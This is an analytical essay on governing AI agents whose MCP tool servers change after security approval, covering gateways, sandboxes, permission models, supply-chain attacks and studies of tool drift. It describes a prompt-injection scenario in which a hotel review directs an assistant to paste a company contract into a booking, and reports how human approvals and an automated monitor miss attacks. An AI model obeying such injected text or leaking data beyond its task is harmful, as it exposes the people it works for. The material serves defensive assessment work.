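Separate controls can each approve an action that none of them would approve if it had all the relevant information. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (June 2026) therefore proposes a single decision, made by a "reasoning plane" based on the agent's plan, the chain of people and agents who delegated the task, and what has happened so far in the session. Four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out the decision, and the action proceeds only if every plane involved confirms. The reasoning plane can allow, deny, pause, postpone or undo an action, pass it to a person, change its inputs, or narrow the agent's permissions.

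The history matters because checking each call alone can miss a harmful sequence, such as reading a contract and then writing to a hotel. Tallam's design addresses such sequences with rules about the session, which serve much the same purpose as labels on data.

There is little evidence for the design so far. Tallam built and tested only the core of the decision engine. The core computed delegated permissions correctly on every trial, decided within a few microseconds, and exposed tampering with its records. These results show that a central decision needn't be slow, but Tallam hasn't run the architecture with a live agent or against an attack benchmark.

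### A booking passes through the controls

Suppose the company lets the staff assistant use the travel server under these controls. The server runs remotely, and a small connector program on the employee's computer passes calls to it. The employee asks for a hotel in Berlin, and the model again reads a review containing an instruction to paste a contract into the special-requests box. This time, the hotel's dishonest owner posted the review.

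| Control | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The document search isn't on the list for a booking task, so the model can't fetch the contract | A contract already in the model's context, or a task that needs the search, for instance to read the company's travel rules |
| Check at each call | A price above the limit, the wrong dates, a long text in the special-requests box | A poor hotel at an allowed price; a secret short enough for the box |
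| Short-lived credential | Use of a stolen token next week, or for a second booking | Misuse within the same booking |
| Process isolation | The connector reading the employee's files and passwords | Anything on the travel company's own machines |
| Outgoing proxy | An upload to any other address | A contract inside an ordinary booking request |
| Log | Nothing directly | Everything, but the team can find out what left and when |

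The last two rows matter most for an assessor. The hotel's owner is a legitimate recipient of bookings, so the outgoing proxy cannot distinguish the theft from a customer's request for a late check-in. Only the check at each call can inspect the text in the request box, and only if somebody has written a rule for it. The safest rule would replace free text with a list of common requests, but guests could then not make unusual ones.

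### Who writes the rules for a new tool

The most serious objection, which the rule about the special-requests box illustrates, is that somebody has to write the policy. The enforcement points may stay the same, but a useful policy depends on what the tool is for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

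Software can draft some of the rules. *AgentBound* (2025) automatically generates a list of permissions for a server and enforces it in a sandbox, with negligible delay. Its study drew on 296 popular servers. AgentBound can't prevent an attack that stays within the declared permissions, so a generated list that is too generous protects very little. *AEGIS* (Priya, Taylor and Araujo, 2026) uses a language model to translate calls from different tools into common categories, so that an administrator can write one rule for all of them, such as a limit on the search radius. It targets only calls that overload a service, but the idea should also apply to other harms.

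Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how well such sorting works. A model read the names, descriptions and input formats of 100 unfamiliar tools and labelled what each could do, such as spend, send or delete. It matched the human labels exactly for 69.0% of the tools and got the main action right for 90.0%. Yan chose many of the tools because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, so the model might do better on a typical set. But it relied entirely on information from the tools' suppliers, and Yan didn't test descriptions written to deceive.

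A strict default is a good answer here, as it is for unlabelled tools in the third view. An unknown tool gets no credentials, no files and no connection except to its own server. The assessor can evaluate that policy now, and it also covers any tool added later. Staff must then request any wider access, and each request needs some of the review required under the first two views.

### Remote servers and young products

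A sandbox on the employee's computer cannot restrict what the travel company's machines do. Supporters can reply, as supporters of labels do, that a remote server receives only what the employer sends it. But even an honest booking includes the traveller's name, dates and payment details, and the employer's controls cannot limit what happens to those details afterwards.

The products are also young. In May 2026 the NSA described MCP-aware security proxies as limited and still maturing, and advised caution with sensitive data. This mainly affects the gateway, which is the new part of the design. Containers and ordinary web proxies don't need to understand MCP and have been tested for many years. The gateway may also hold the credentials for every server behind it, which would make it an attractive target, so a threat model should list it as a component that an attacker might take over.

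### When people stop reading the prompts

When the policy doesn't cover a call, the system usually asks the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is little evidence that users miss dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them caught it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check by a model blocked 89% of the same commands.

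Anthropic sells the automated check, and testers in an artificial project may take less care than people with their own files at stake. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them. Even after Anthropic strengthened the automated check, it missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried against it. An assessor can report that rate, but she can't treat the check as a rule that always holds.

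Prompting users less often doesn't necessarily help them block unwanted actions. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Some were asked to approve every action, while others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among participants who set them. These participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

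ASD's ACSC and its partners want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval, and they reserve approval for actions that could have serious consequences or are hard to reverse. For the Berlin trip, that could mean a single prompt before payment, showing the hotel, the price and the exact text being sent outside the company. The employee would have a fair chance of noticing a contract in the special-requests box, unless she had already approved 50 other prompts that morning.

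## Fifth view: this is the old problem of plugins and packages

The fifth view holds that most of the problem is familiar from older platforms. Browsers, phones and package managers (programs that fetch software libraries and the other libraries those need) all run code written after the platform came out. On this view, a tool that an agent gains after its assessment is another plugin, so an assessor should start with the methods those platforms developed and the record of how those methods failed. For example, phone users were tapping "allow" without reading the request long before language models had tools.

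The case for this view is strong. Google can't list next year's Chrome extensions, but security teams still approve Chrome because they can describe what any extension can do and which permissions it must request first. The other four views also rely on techniques older than today's agents: hashes, change control, information-flow labels and sandboxes.

The Five Eyes guidance takes this position almost explicitly. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to handle agents "within established cyber security frameworks", because "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". For outside components, they point to software bills of materials, which list a program's components, and to SLSA, a framework for proving how a program was built and from what source.

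A few weeks later the NSA, which co-wrote that guidance, said in its own paper on MCP that agents bring "novel and systemic risks that established cyber defense strategies do not adequately address". It named tools that agents call at runtime, agents that trust each other's output unchecked, and context that leaks from one task into another. The two documents are closer than these quotations suggest. The NSA paper also calls authentication, authorization and input validation necessary, and ends by advising adopters to learn from earlier plugin ecosystems. The Five Eyes guidance acknowledges that controls designed for people don't always work for agents. The useful question is which of the old lessons apply to agents.

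### Permissions and renewed consent

A Chrome extension comes with a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it needs. The documentation of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, treats the permissions a user has granted as the maximum the extension may have unless the user agrees to more. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, if an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission.

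Developers dislike this rule. Idrees (2025), in *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update*, complained that one small bug fix could cut off thousands of users, and insisted that his update asked for nothing new. Oliver Dunk replied that the release had added access to `http://localhost:3000`, an address on the user's own machine. It was probably left over from testing. The developer hadn't noticed the change, but comparing two lists was enough to detect it.

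MCP has no such rule, but an agent's client could adopt one now. If the staff assistant's calendar gained a field for outside guests, the client would switch the calendar off until an administrator accepted the change. Chrome would still have an advantage, because an extension runs inside the browser and has to go through it to read a page, whereas the calendar's supplier can change what its own machines do without going through the client.

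Renewed consent also does nothing if an attacker needs only the permissions that users have already granted. CyberScoop reports that John Tuckner, founder of the extension security company Secure Annex, bought an extension called "Website Blocker" for $50 and quickly made it redirect traffic. Attackers buy extensions too. The Hacker News (2026) traces the sale of QuickLens, an image-search extension whose developer put it up for sale in October 2025, two days after publishing it. A new owner appeared on 1 February 2026, and a malicious update followed on 17 February. The extension kept doing its original job, so users had little reason to suspect anything.

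QuickLens had about 7,000 users and had once held the store's "featured" badge. According to eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware*, the malicious update expanded the extension's permissions and stripped protective headers from every page users visited. Some permissions carry no warning, so adding them doesn't trigger a prompt. Even when a prompt appears, a user who has relied on an extension for months will probably accept.

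Store review has a similar gap. SecurityWeek (2026) describes an extension with over 300,000 installs that OX Security caught sending users' ChatGPT conversations to outside domains. The extension was removed but later returned to the store. A clean version came out in late July 2026, and an update about two weeks later added a new payload in 21 lines of code. Reviewers also miss extensions that closely resemble ones they have already vetted. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, 2024) reports that such extensions made up 86% of the rule-breaking ones in Chrome's store and stayed up for months or years.

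### event-stream and XZ Utils

Two attacks on software packages show how much can go wrong when a project gets a new maintainer.

event-stream was a popular package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. In 2018 a newcomer called "right9ctrl" made a series of useful contributions, and the original author then handed over the project, as CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* recounts. In September, version 3.3.6 added a small library called `flatmap-stream` as a dependency. Developers who took the update received that library as well, usually without having heard of it.

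The library contained encrypted code, and the decryption key was the description of whichever package was loading it. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the code did nothing except in the build process of Copay, a bitcoin wallet. There it added a program that stole the keys of accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash. A reviewer who ran the library anywhere else would have seen nothing wrong. npm's security team learned of the code on 26 November, eleven weeks after the release.

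The attack on XZ Utils, a compression library in most versions of Linux, took far longer to prepare. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch, which was harmless, in October 2021. Over the next year, according to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), other accounts, probably fake, pressed the overworked maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in February 2024 published version 5.6.0 with a hidden backdoor that let an attacker run commands on some Linux machines without logging in. Andres Freund discovered it in March, after the backdoored versions had reached development editions of Debian and Fedora.

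The two bad releases would have passed a signature check. Collin, who posts as Larhzu, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed them. The project had authorized Jia Tan to make releases.

Provenance checks might have worked better. The backdoor needed a modified build script that was in the release archive but not in the public source repository. Many harmless files also appear only in the archive, so the extra one didn't stand out. If Linux distributions had built XZ directly from the repository, or demanded proof that the archive came from it, this version of the attack would have failed. But Jia Tan could also commit to the repository, so he could have put the script there and hoped that nobody read it closely, as he did with the test files that hid the rest of the backdoor.

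| Method | What it assumes | Where that broke down |
|---|---|---|
| Permission manifest | The platform controls everything the code could harm | Website Blocker did harm with permissions it already had |
| Renewed consent | Harm needs a new permission, and the user will refuse it | Users trust an extension they already use |
| Store review | Later versions behave like the reviewed one | A clean release came two weeks before a harmful one |
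| Signed releases | The holder of the key is honest | Jia Tan's signature was valid |
| Provenance | Somebody has read the source | Few people examined XZ's test files |

All of these can fail for agent tools in the same way, and the signed and pinned tool definitions of the first view share the weakness that XZ exposed. Supporters of the fifth view can accept this, since they claim that the failures are familiar too. An assessor who knows about event-stream would state in her report that it expires if a tool's owner or maintainer changes, even if the code stays the same.

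### Can a right ever leak?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked a more general version of the assessor's question in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They wanted to know whether anyone could check in advance that a permission would never reach the wrong user in a system where users, files and permissions can be added and removed.

Their model is a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects count as objects too. The cell *P*[*s*, *o*] holds the rights that subject *s* has over object *o*. A fixed list of commands can change the table. Each command first tests whether certain rights are present, and if they are, it carries out a short series of basic operations: entering or deleting a right, or creating or destroying a subject or object. For example, the command

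if own ∈ *P*[*s*, *f*], then enter read into *P*[*s*′, *f*]

lets the owner of a file *f* give somebody else permission to read it.

A command leaks a right if it enters the right into a cell that didn't contain it. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands, however long, leaks it. Owners share files all the time, which counts as a leak under this definition, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before checking whether it is safe.

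The staff assistant fits this model fairly well. The employees, the assistant and the tool servers are subjects, and the documents are objects. Connecting the travel server creates a subject, and giving it a login adds rights. The assessor wants to know whether the travel company can ever obtain the right to read a contract.

Harrison and colleagues proved that the general question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every system and every starting table. They did this by showing that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a list of rules. Each rule specifies which symbol to write, which way to move the head and which state to enter next, based on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head.

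1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself.
2. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
3. The machine's state is another right. Only the subject under the head holds it.
4. Each rule becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state, enters the new symbol, and gives the new state to the neighbouring subject. If the head moves past the end of the used tape, the command also creates a new subject.
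5. The machine's final state is a right like any other, so it leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state.

A program that could always decide safety could decide whether any Turing machine will ever reach its final state, which mathematicians already knew was impossible.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the original paper, but the main theorem stands. They also proved that the question remains undecidable for one particular subject and one particular object. An assessor needs this form of the question because she cares about the travel company and the contract.

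A program can decide safety, however, if each command may perform only one basic operation, because any possible leak can then be reached by a reasonably short sequence of commands. Harrison and colleagues considered such systems too simple to be realistic. If no command can create anything, the table keeps its size and a program can in principle search every version of it. With *g* rights there are at most 2^(*g*|*S*||*O*|) versions, where |*S*| and |*O*| are the numbers of subjects and objects. Four subjects, ten objects and three rights already allow 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶. Harrison and colleagues showed that this case is PSPACE-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially in practice. Other restrictions make safety much faster to decide. In the same year, as O'Reilly's *Foundational Results* notes, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system whose safety a program can decide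 in time proportional to the system's size.

### What follows for agents

An agent that can add tool servers corresponds to a system with a create command. Fixing the tool set removes that command, which makes the question about rights decidable, though answering it by brute force may still take too long.

A designer can also keep the create command and restrict the others. Tripunitara and Li give a small example in which a user owns a file. Users can create any number of new users and files and can hand over ownership. Only one command can give someone the right to read a file, and whoever uses it must already have that right. The two-sentence proof is that nobody has the right at the start, so nobody can ever get it, no matter how many users are created.

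An assessor can look for the same kind of argument. Suppose only an administrator can give a tool server access to the contracts, no server can pass its access on, and the administrator never gives it to a server from outside the company. Then employees can connect a thousand new servers, and none will gain the right to read a contract. Under the third and fourth views, an assessor also tries to make statements like this one, which depend on the rules for change and not on the list of tools.

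The theorem does not show that securing an agent is hopeless, although some recent papers come close to that conclusion. The survey *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025) argues that an agent with memory and tools can carry out any computation, so predicting whether it will take a sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem (whether a given program ever finishes). It concludes that nobody can quantify the risk in advance. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) gives an explicit proof using an agent that runs a harmless program *p* and, if *p* finishes, runs a dangerous program *q*. Always predicting whether such an agent is safe would require solving the halting problem for *p*. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the question becomes decidable but is still PSPACE-complete.

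These proofs seem right, but they also apply to a browser extension or a ten-line script that runs *p* and then *q*. If anything, they support the fifth view, since people have lived with the same limit on ordinary software for decades. The proofs also rule out only a perfect predictor. A sandbox with no network connection prevents every program inside it from uploading a file, without having to predict which ones would try. It will also block some harmless programs, which the theorems allow. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result shouldn't discourage people from verifying operating systems, but that they have to work on restricted or individual cases.

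A proof about rights can miss an information leak that matters to the company. Suppose the staff assistant is allowed to read a contract and send a booking. If it pastes the contract into the booking's special-requests box, the travel company learns the contents, even though the right to read the contract never appears in the travel company's row. Harrison and colleagues can represent indirect reading with a command that enters a read right and immediately deletes it, but whoever builds the model has to realise that a booking can carry a contract. The assessor also can't treat the assistant as a trusted subject and remove it from the table, because text in a hotel review may be able to direct its actions.

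### Where agents differ from browsers

The main argument that this problem is new is that an agent's model reads a tool's description during its tasks and may follow instructions in it. A browser extension's description may persuade a person to install it, but has no effect after that. Tool descriptions can also influence agents without containing instructions. ASD's ACSC and its partners report that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and they recommend a standard format that avoids persuasive language.

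Supporters of the fifth view reply that attackers have always found ways to turn data into commands. The NSA compares part of MCP's trouble to a class of flaws in OWASP's 2017 list, in which a program unpacks stored data and ends up running code hidden in it. Web developers also had to deal with SQL injection, where text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. But developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately. The critics have the better argument here, because a language model receives commands and data as one stream of text, and nobody has found a separator that always keeps them apart.

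Their argument is weaker when they point out that an agent's choice of tools isn't fixed in code. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, contrast agents with conventional distributed systems, where the code determines which component calls which. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds that the sequence of an agent's calls depends partly on untrusted data. But the 1976 model already lets commands run in any order, because Harrison and colleagues knew that real users act unpredictably. A proof that covers every order of calls holds whether a person, a program or a language model picks the order.

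The difference matters more for deciding how much permission to give. An extension's manifest can be tight because its code is fixed and its developer knows what the code needs. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from company records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, and only the second plan requires permission to disclose them. Nobody can write as tight a manifest for the assistant before it has chosen a plan. The company has to either grant enough permission for any plan, which is more than most plans need, or decide during the task. Permission can also become outdated before the assistant uses it, for instance if a contact's address changes after someone has approved a message to that contact. Zhou and Zhang want to keep the principles of granting the least privilege and checking every access, but they think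 both need adapting.

Finally, a phone keeps one app's data away from another's, while all of an agent's tools feed the same context. Security engineers have long called the resulting problem a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without a privilege tricks a program that has it into using it on their behalf. ASD's ACSC and its partners use the term for a scenario where an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, then uses the agent's wide privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent did everything under its own identity. The established remedy of giving the program fewer privileges also works for agents.

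But an attacker who wants to confuse an ordinary program usually has to find a bug in it, and its developers can fix the bug. An agent is useful because it reads what its tools return and changes its plans accordingly. The developers of the staff assistant can't remove that ability, so they have to limit what the assistant may do after reading a stranger's text. The permission systems of browsers and phones were mostly not designed to track whether a program has read such text.

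## How fast do tools change after approval?

The second view works only if a team can reassess tools about as fast as they change. For a long time nobody knew whether that was realistic, because security studies of MCP servers usually looked at them on a single date. Four studies from 2026 follow servers over time. Their headline figures range from 3.3% to 54.6%, mostly because the studies count different things over different periods.

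### Changes to registry entries

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked the official MCP registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. A program checked the registry every four hours and saved a copy whenever something had changed, producing 120 copies that covered 19,099 servers. Bharti hashed each server's whole entry and, separately, its description, then checked whether either hash ever changed from its first value.

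Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed in some way, and 3.3% had a new description. The first figure seems reliable, since it was 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3% in three separate 30-day periods. After 89 days, 19.1% had changed and 6.9% had a new description, but these figures cover only the servers present at the start, when the registry was about a fifth of its later size. About three-quarters of servers never changed.

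The description in this study is a registry blurb of at most 100 characters. Bharti never observed the text that a server sends the model for each tool, or the tools' input formats. A supplier could rewrite every tool on a server, and that server could still be among the three-quarters that "never changed".

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, used the registry's own version history. In August 2026 it held 21,643 servers, but only 8,900 had published more than one version, so only those could show a change. (That proportion looks right. Lane (2026), in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*, counted the registry in the same month and found that 59.5% of servers had published exactly once.) Of the 8,900:

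- 51.1% changed their description, packages or network address at least once;
- 40.6% made a "silent" change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed;
- 4.2%, or 370 servers, moved their remote address to a different host under the same name.

These are about 21%, 17% and 1.7% of the whole registry. "Silent" also overstates the problem, since most of these changes were rewritten descriptions, which anyone comparing two versions would see. The 370 moves are more worrying, because a client that follows the new address sends its data to a different machine. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but nothing in the registry distinguishes a migration from a takeover.

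Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. That time appears to be measured from when the server was first published, not from when somebody reviewed it, and the median leaves out every server that stayed the same. It therefore doesn't support Kraishan's conclusion that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. A likelier explanation for the quick changes is that developers publish, notice a mistake and publish again.

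Like Bharti's study, Kraishan's cannot detect changes to tool definitions. None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the registry has no place to store one.

### Why the daily rate misleads

On a typical day, 1.465% of the entries in Bharti's data changed. It is tempting to turn this into a monthly figure by compounding. If every entry has a 98.535% chance of getting through a day unchanged, the share that has changed after 30 days should be

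1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 0.358,

or 35.8%. The measured share was 11.9%, a third of that. At 89 days, compounding predicts 73%, and the measured share was 19%.

The formula assumes that every server is equally likely to change. If each server *i* has its own daily chance *p*ᵢ, the expected share after *n* days is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ over all servers. This expression levels off as *p*ᵢ grows, because a server that changes ten times still counts only once. When the rates differ, the expected share is therefore always lower than what the formula gives for the average rate.

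If 900 of 1,000 servers never change and the other 100 each have a 14.65% chance of changing each day, the average daily rate is still 1.465%. After 30 days, about 99 servers, or 9.9%, have changed at least once. That figure barely rises over the next month because almost all the servers that can change already have. Changes in the real registry are also concentrated in a minority of servers, though less extremely. Among the 18,748 servers that Bharti could follow for long enough, 4,652 accounted for all 15,805 changes, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of them.

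The daily rate is still the right number for estimating workload, since a reviewer has to look at the tenth change to a server as well as the first. But it doesn't measure how many approvals have gone out of date.

### Past drift as a guide

Even if a few servers make most of the changes, re-auditing those first can miss most of the servers that change later. Bharti ranked servers by their changes during the first 44 days and picked the top 5%. That group contained 26% of the known servers whose entries later changed and 19% of those whose descriptions later changed. With 60 days of history, the figures were 29% and 22%.

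Past changes predict future ones. Of the servers that rewrote their description in the first half of the period, 13.8% did so again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the rest. But at the 44-day mark, only 613 of 12,193 servers had ever changed their description, and an audit of 5% of servers would cover 609. Anyone who audits more than that has to choose among servers with no recorded changes, which Bharti's program ordered by name.

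The ranking also can't include servers that don't exist yet, and these made up about half of the servers whose descriptions later changed. When they are counted, the top 5% of the ranking included only 9% to 12% of all the servers that changed. New servers also change most often. In a group that Bharti could follow from arrival, changes fell from 20.2 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth.

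These limits matter less to a company with 20 approved servers, which can check all 20, than to the registries and scanning services whose verdicts it may rely on. Bharti runs a commercial scanner and found that 747 of its 18,543 current verdicts, about 4%, referred to descriptions that were no longer published. Roughly half of those were already out of date when issued, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. Bharti recommends rescanning a description whenever its hash changes, which happens about 39 times a day across the whole registry, and rescanning everything else regularly.

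Kraishan suggests using drift as a warning sign of poor security in general. A scanner searched the servers' source code for risky patterns, and servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding compared with servers without one. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If 10% of the servers without a silent change had a finding, this ratio would mean that about 25% of the servers with a silent change did, making them two and a half times as likely to have one.

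The ratio does not show that drift makes servers insecure. Most of the high-severity findings concerned servers that accept network connections without a login, and rewriting a description doesn't remove a login. Kraishan's explanation is that careless maintainers probably cause both the drift and the security problems. Larger projects may also publish more versions and have more code for the scanner to flag, and the 2.96 ratio isn't adjusted for size. The scanner is also unreliable. Kraishan checked a sample of its findings by hand, and only 56% were real. An assessor could reasonably use drift to decide which server to inspect first, but not treat drift alone as a finding.

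### Changes to the tools themselves

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the tools in the first and latest versions of 515 servers from the npm package registry, which had 9,273 published versions in total. Of the original tools, 32.5% had been modified and 22.1% removed, a total of 54.6%. The most common changes were reworded tool descriptions and new tools.

The 54.6% figure is the highest of the four headline figures, but it has no time unit. One server's first and latest versions may be a week apart and another's more than a year, so nobody can convert it to a monthly rate. The researchers also found their servers through popular lists and keyword searches and kept only those that still ran, which excludes most of the abandoned projects that make the registry look so stable.

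In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) examined 604 releases of 39 servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. Some of the servers were official reference servers, which exist mainly as examples, and the rest were among the most downloaded from other suppliers. Across 337 pairs of successive releases of the reference servers, they found 109 changes to existing tools. Across 228 pairs from other suppliers, they found 1,895, or about eight per pair. An assessor who tested a reassessment process on the reference servers would badly underestimate the work involved.

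Users often won't hear about changes to a tool after they approve it. Ameur and colleagues examined a total of eight clients, software kits and scanners, and could determine the behaviour of six. None of the six asked for new approval when a tool's input format began to accept more.

### Changes behind a fixed version

A tool's behavior can also change while its recorded version stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 59 tools on 16 real servers. They picked servers that came from reputable publishers and needed no password, recorded the exact version of each, and called only tools that read data. They sent each tool a fixed set of requests three times to see how much its answers normally varied, then repeated the requests eleven times over 77 days.

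Seven tools moved beyond their normal variation, although every recorded version stayed the same:

- Three belonged to a weather service, where new answers are what anyone would expect.
- One recommended pages from the documentation of Amazon's cloud service. On a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (completely different), it had moved 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55. Two other tools on the same server didn't move at all.
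- Three changed after the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same recorded versions. The servers depended on a library for which their developers had specified only a range of versions, and the wording of their error messages changed.

The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of these. Seven out of 59 is 11.9%, which matches Bharti's monthly figure only by coincidence. The 59 tools weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 23%. Ten of the 35 tools that always answered identically returned nothing but errors, so their consistency is not good evidence of stability.

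Some changes of this kind affect security. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports that version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, could alter data even in its read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 refused the same request. A client comparing tool descriptions would have missed this fix, and would also have missed a change that removed the protection. The same paper describes two releases of GitHub's server that respond differently to a request to create a repository with only a name: the newer release makes the repository private, and the older one makes it public. A company that returned to the older release because of an unrelated bug could start publishing its code.

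### What each figure counts

| Study | What it followed | What counts as a change | Period | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharti | Registry entries | Any field, including the version number | 30 days | 11.9% |
| Bharti | Registry entries | The short description | 30 days | 3.3% |
| Kraishan | Servers with several versions | Description, packages or address | Up to 11 months | 51.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tools in servers' first versions | Modified or gone in the latest version | Varies by server | 54.6% |
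| Chen and colleagues | Read-only tools | Different answers at the same version | 77 days | 7 of 59 |

In Kraishan's registry study, 3,242 servers, or 15% of the registry, had rewritten descriptions over a history of up to eleven months. Bharti's registry study found a lower figure, 6.9% after 89 days, but the two results are compatible.

Both averages probably understate how much the servers people use change. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers that run locally from npm. Only 48.8% worked and another 13.3% needed a login, so about 38% appeared to be dead. If 38% of the whole registry were dead and dead servers never changed, Bharti's 11.9% would rise to about 19% among live servers. This correction is rough, but an agent is more likely to be using a live server.

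Availability is a separate matter from drift. Liu and colleagues also tested 1,869 remote servers every week, and the share responding properly fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. *Exposed by Design* (2026) scanned the internet for MCP servers and could no longer reach 41.6% of them three days later, probably because many were temporary test machines. A server that stops answering may ruin the agent's task, but it doesn't by itself give an attacker anything new, so these figures shouldn't be added to those for drift.

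### How much drift is harmless?

Most changes to existing tools probably leave old requests valid, though none of the four studies set out to measure this. The best evidence comes from Ameur and colleagues, who found 2,004 such changes. Of these, 807 changed only the description or title, and the other 1,197 affected the input format. Among the input changes, 580 left every old request valid. Developers regard that kind of update as safe, but 412 of the 580 also let the agent send something it couldn't send before.

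Many of those additions were trivial, such as a new way to sort results, so two of the researchers labelled the new inputs by hand and a third settled their disagreements. At least 76 changes added or widened an input that controls what the tool acts on, where data goes or how a command runs. In one case, a tool that runs commands gained an input for choosing the command interpreter, so a rule that blocks dangerous commands in one interpreter might no longer work.

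That is about 4% of all the changes. It is a minimum, because the researchers didn't label the changes that broke old requests, and a reworded description can contain a prompt injection. Another sample might also give a very different share, since two servers accounted for 62 of the 84 changes that an automatic labeller had flagged as risky. The 4% covers changes that could matter to an assessor, not attacks. Kraishan's scanner found no openly malicious tool descriptions in the code of 14,353 servers, although it would have missed disguised ones.

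Tool changes that don't harm security can still make agents perform worse. When Liu and colleagues gave agents realistically updated versions of their tools, task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### What this means for a review interval

Suppose an agent uses 20 servers and a team reviews them once a month. If the servers change independently and at Bharti's average rate, the chance that at least one entry has changed by the next review is

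1 − (1 − 0.119)²⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The rate can be compounded here because the calculation covers 20 different servers, not 30 days of the same one. The chance that at least one of the 20 changes a tool description within a month is 49%. With only five servers, the chance is 47% for any change and 15% for descriptions alone. If an agent uses many servers, a monthly report will be out of date most of the time, even if each server rarely changes.

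The work may be manageable. At 1.465% a day, 20 servers produce about 0.3 changes a day. A reviewer who needs half a day for each change would be busy about 15% of the time, and by the simple estimate used for the second view, the threat model would be current for the other 85%. But popular servers are updated much more often. The 45 packages that Ameur and colleagues considered published 1,856 releases in 21 months, or about two a month each. Twenty such servers would produce 1.3 releases a day, and the threat model would be current only about a third of the time. A team in that position has to skip some releases or use software to filter out the trivial ones.

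So a hash check at each load is a better main trigger than a calendar, though the calendar is still useful for changes that no hash can detect. For those changes, the 90-day limit suggested for the staff assistant's report looks too long, since the documentation recommender was giving completely different answers by day 55. Repeating a fixed set of harmless requests every week would have caught this much earlier. To test tools that write data or spend money this way, the team would need a test account or a resettable copy, which suppliers don't always offer.

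Newly published servers deserve closer attention because they change about three times as often in their first week as in their tenth. A company that doesn't urgently need a new server could wait a couple of months before approving it, and avoid reviewing the same tool several times.

These rates are a poor guide to attacks, because attackers choose their own timing. The new owner of the QuickLens browser extension released a malicious update after 16 days, which a monthly review could easily have missed. More frequent reviews reduce the time that a harmful change can go unnoticed, but the change may do its harm within a minute.

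### The missing measurement

Nobody has measured how long a typical approval stays valid. The registry studies cover many servers but contain no data on their tools. The studies with tool data cover only a few dozen or a few hundred servers, mostly packages that run locally. But Afsar found that the share of registered servers available only remotely rose from 42.6% to 49.7% in 39 days last summer. The supplier of a remote-only server can change its code without publishing anything.

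*MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest collection of tool definitions so far, with 284,845 tool records. The records come from a single snapshot in June 2026, and the paper leaves repeated observations to future releases. The collection also links servers to thousands of projects whose settings mention them, so a later version could give more weight to servers that people have chosen.

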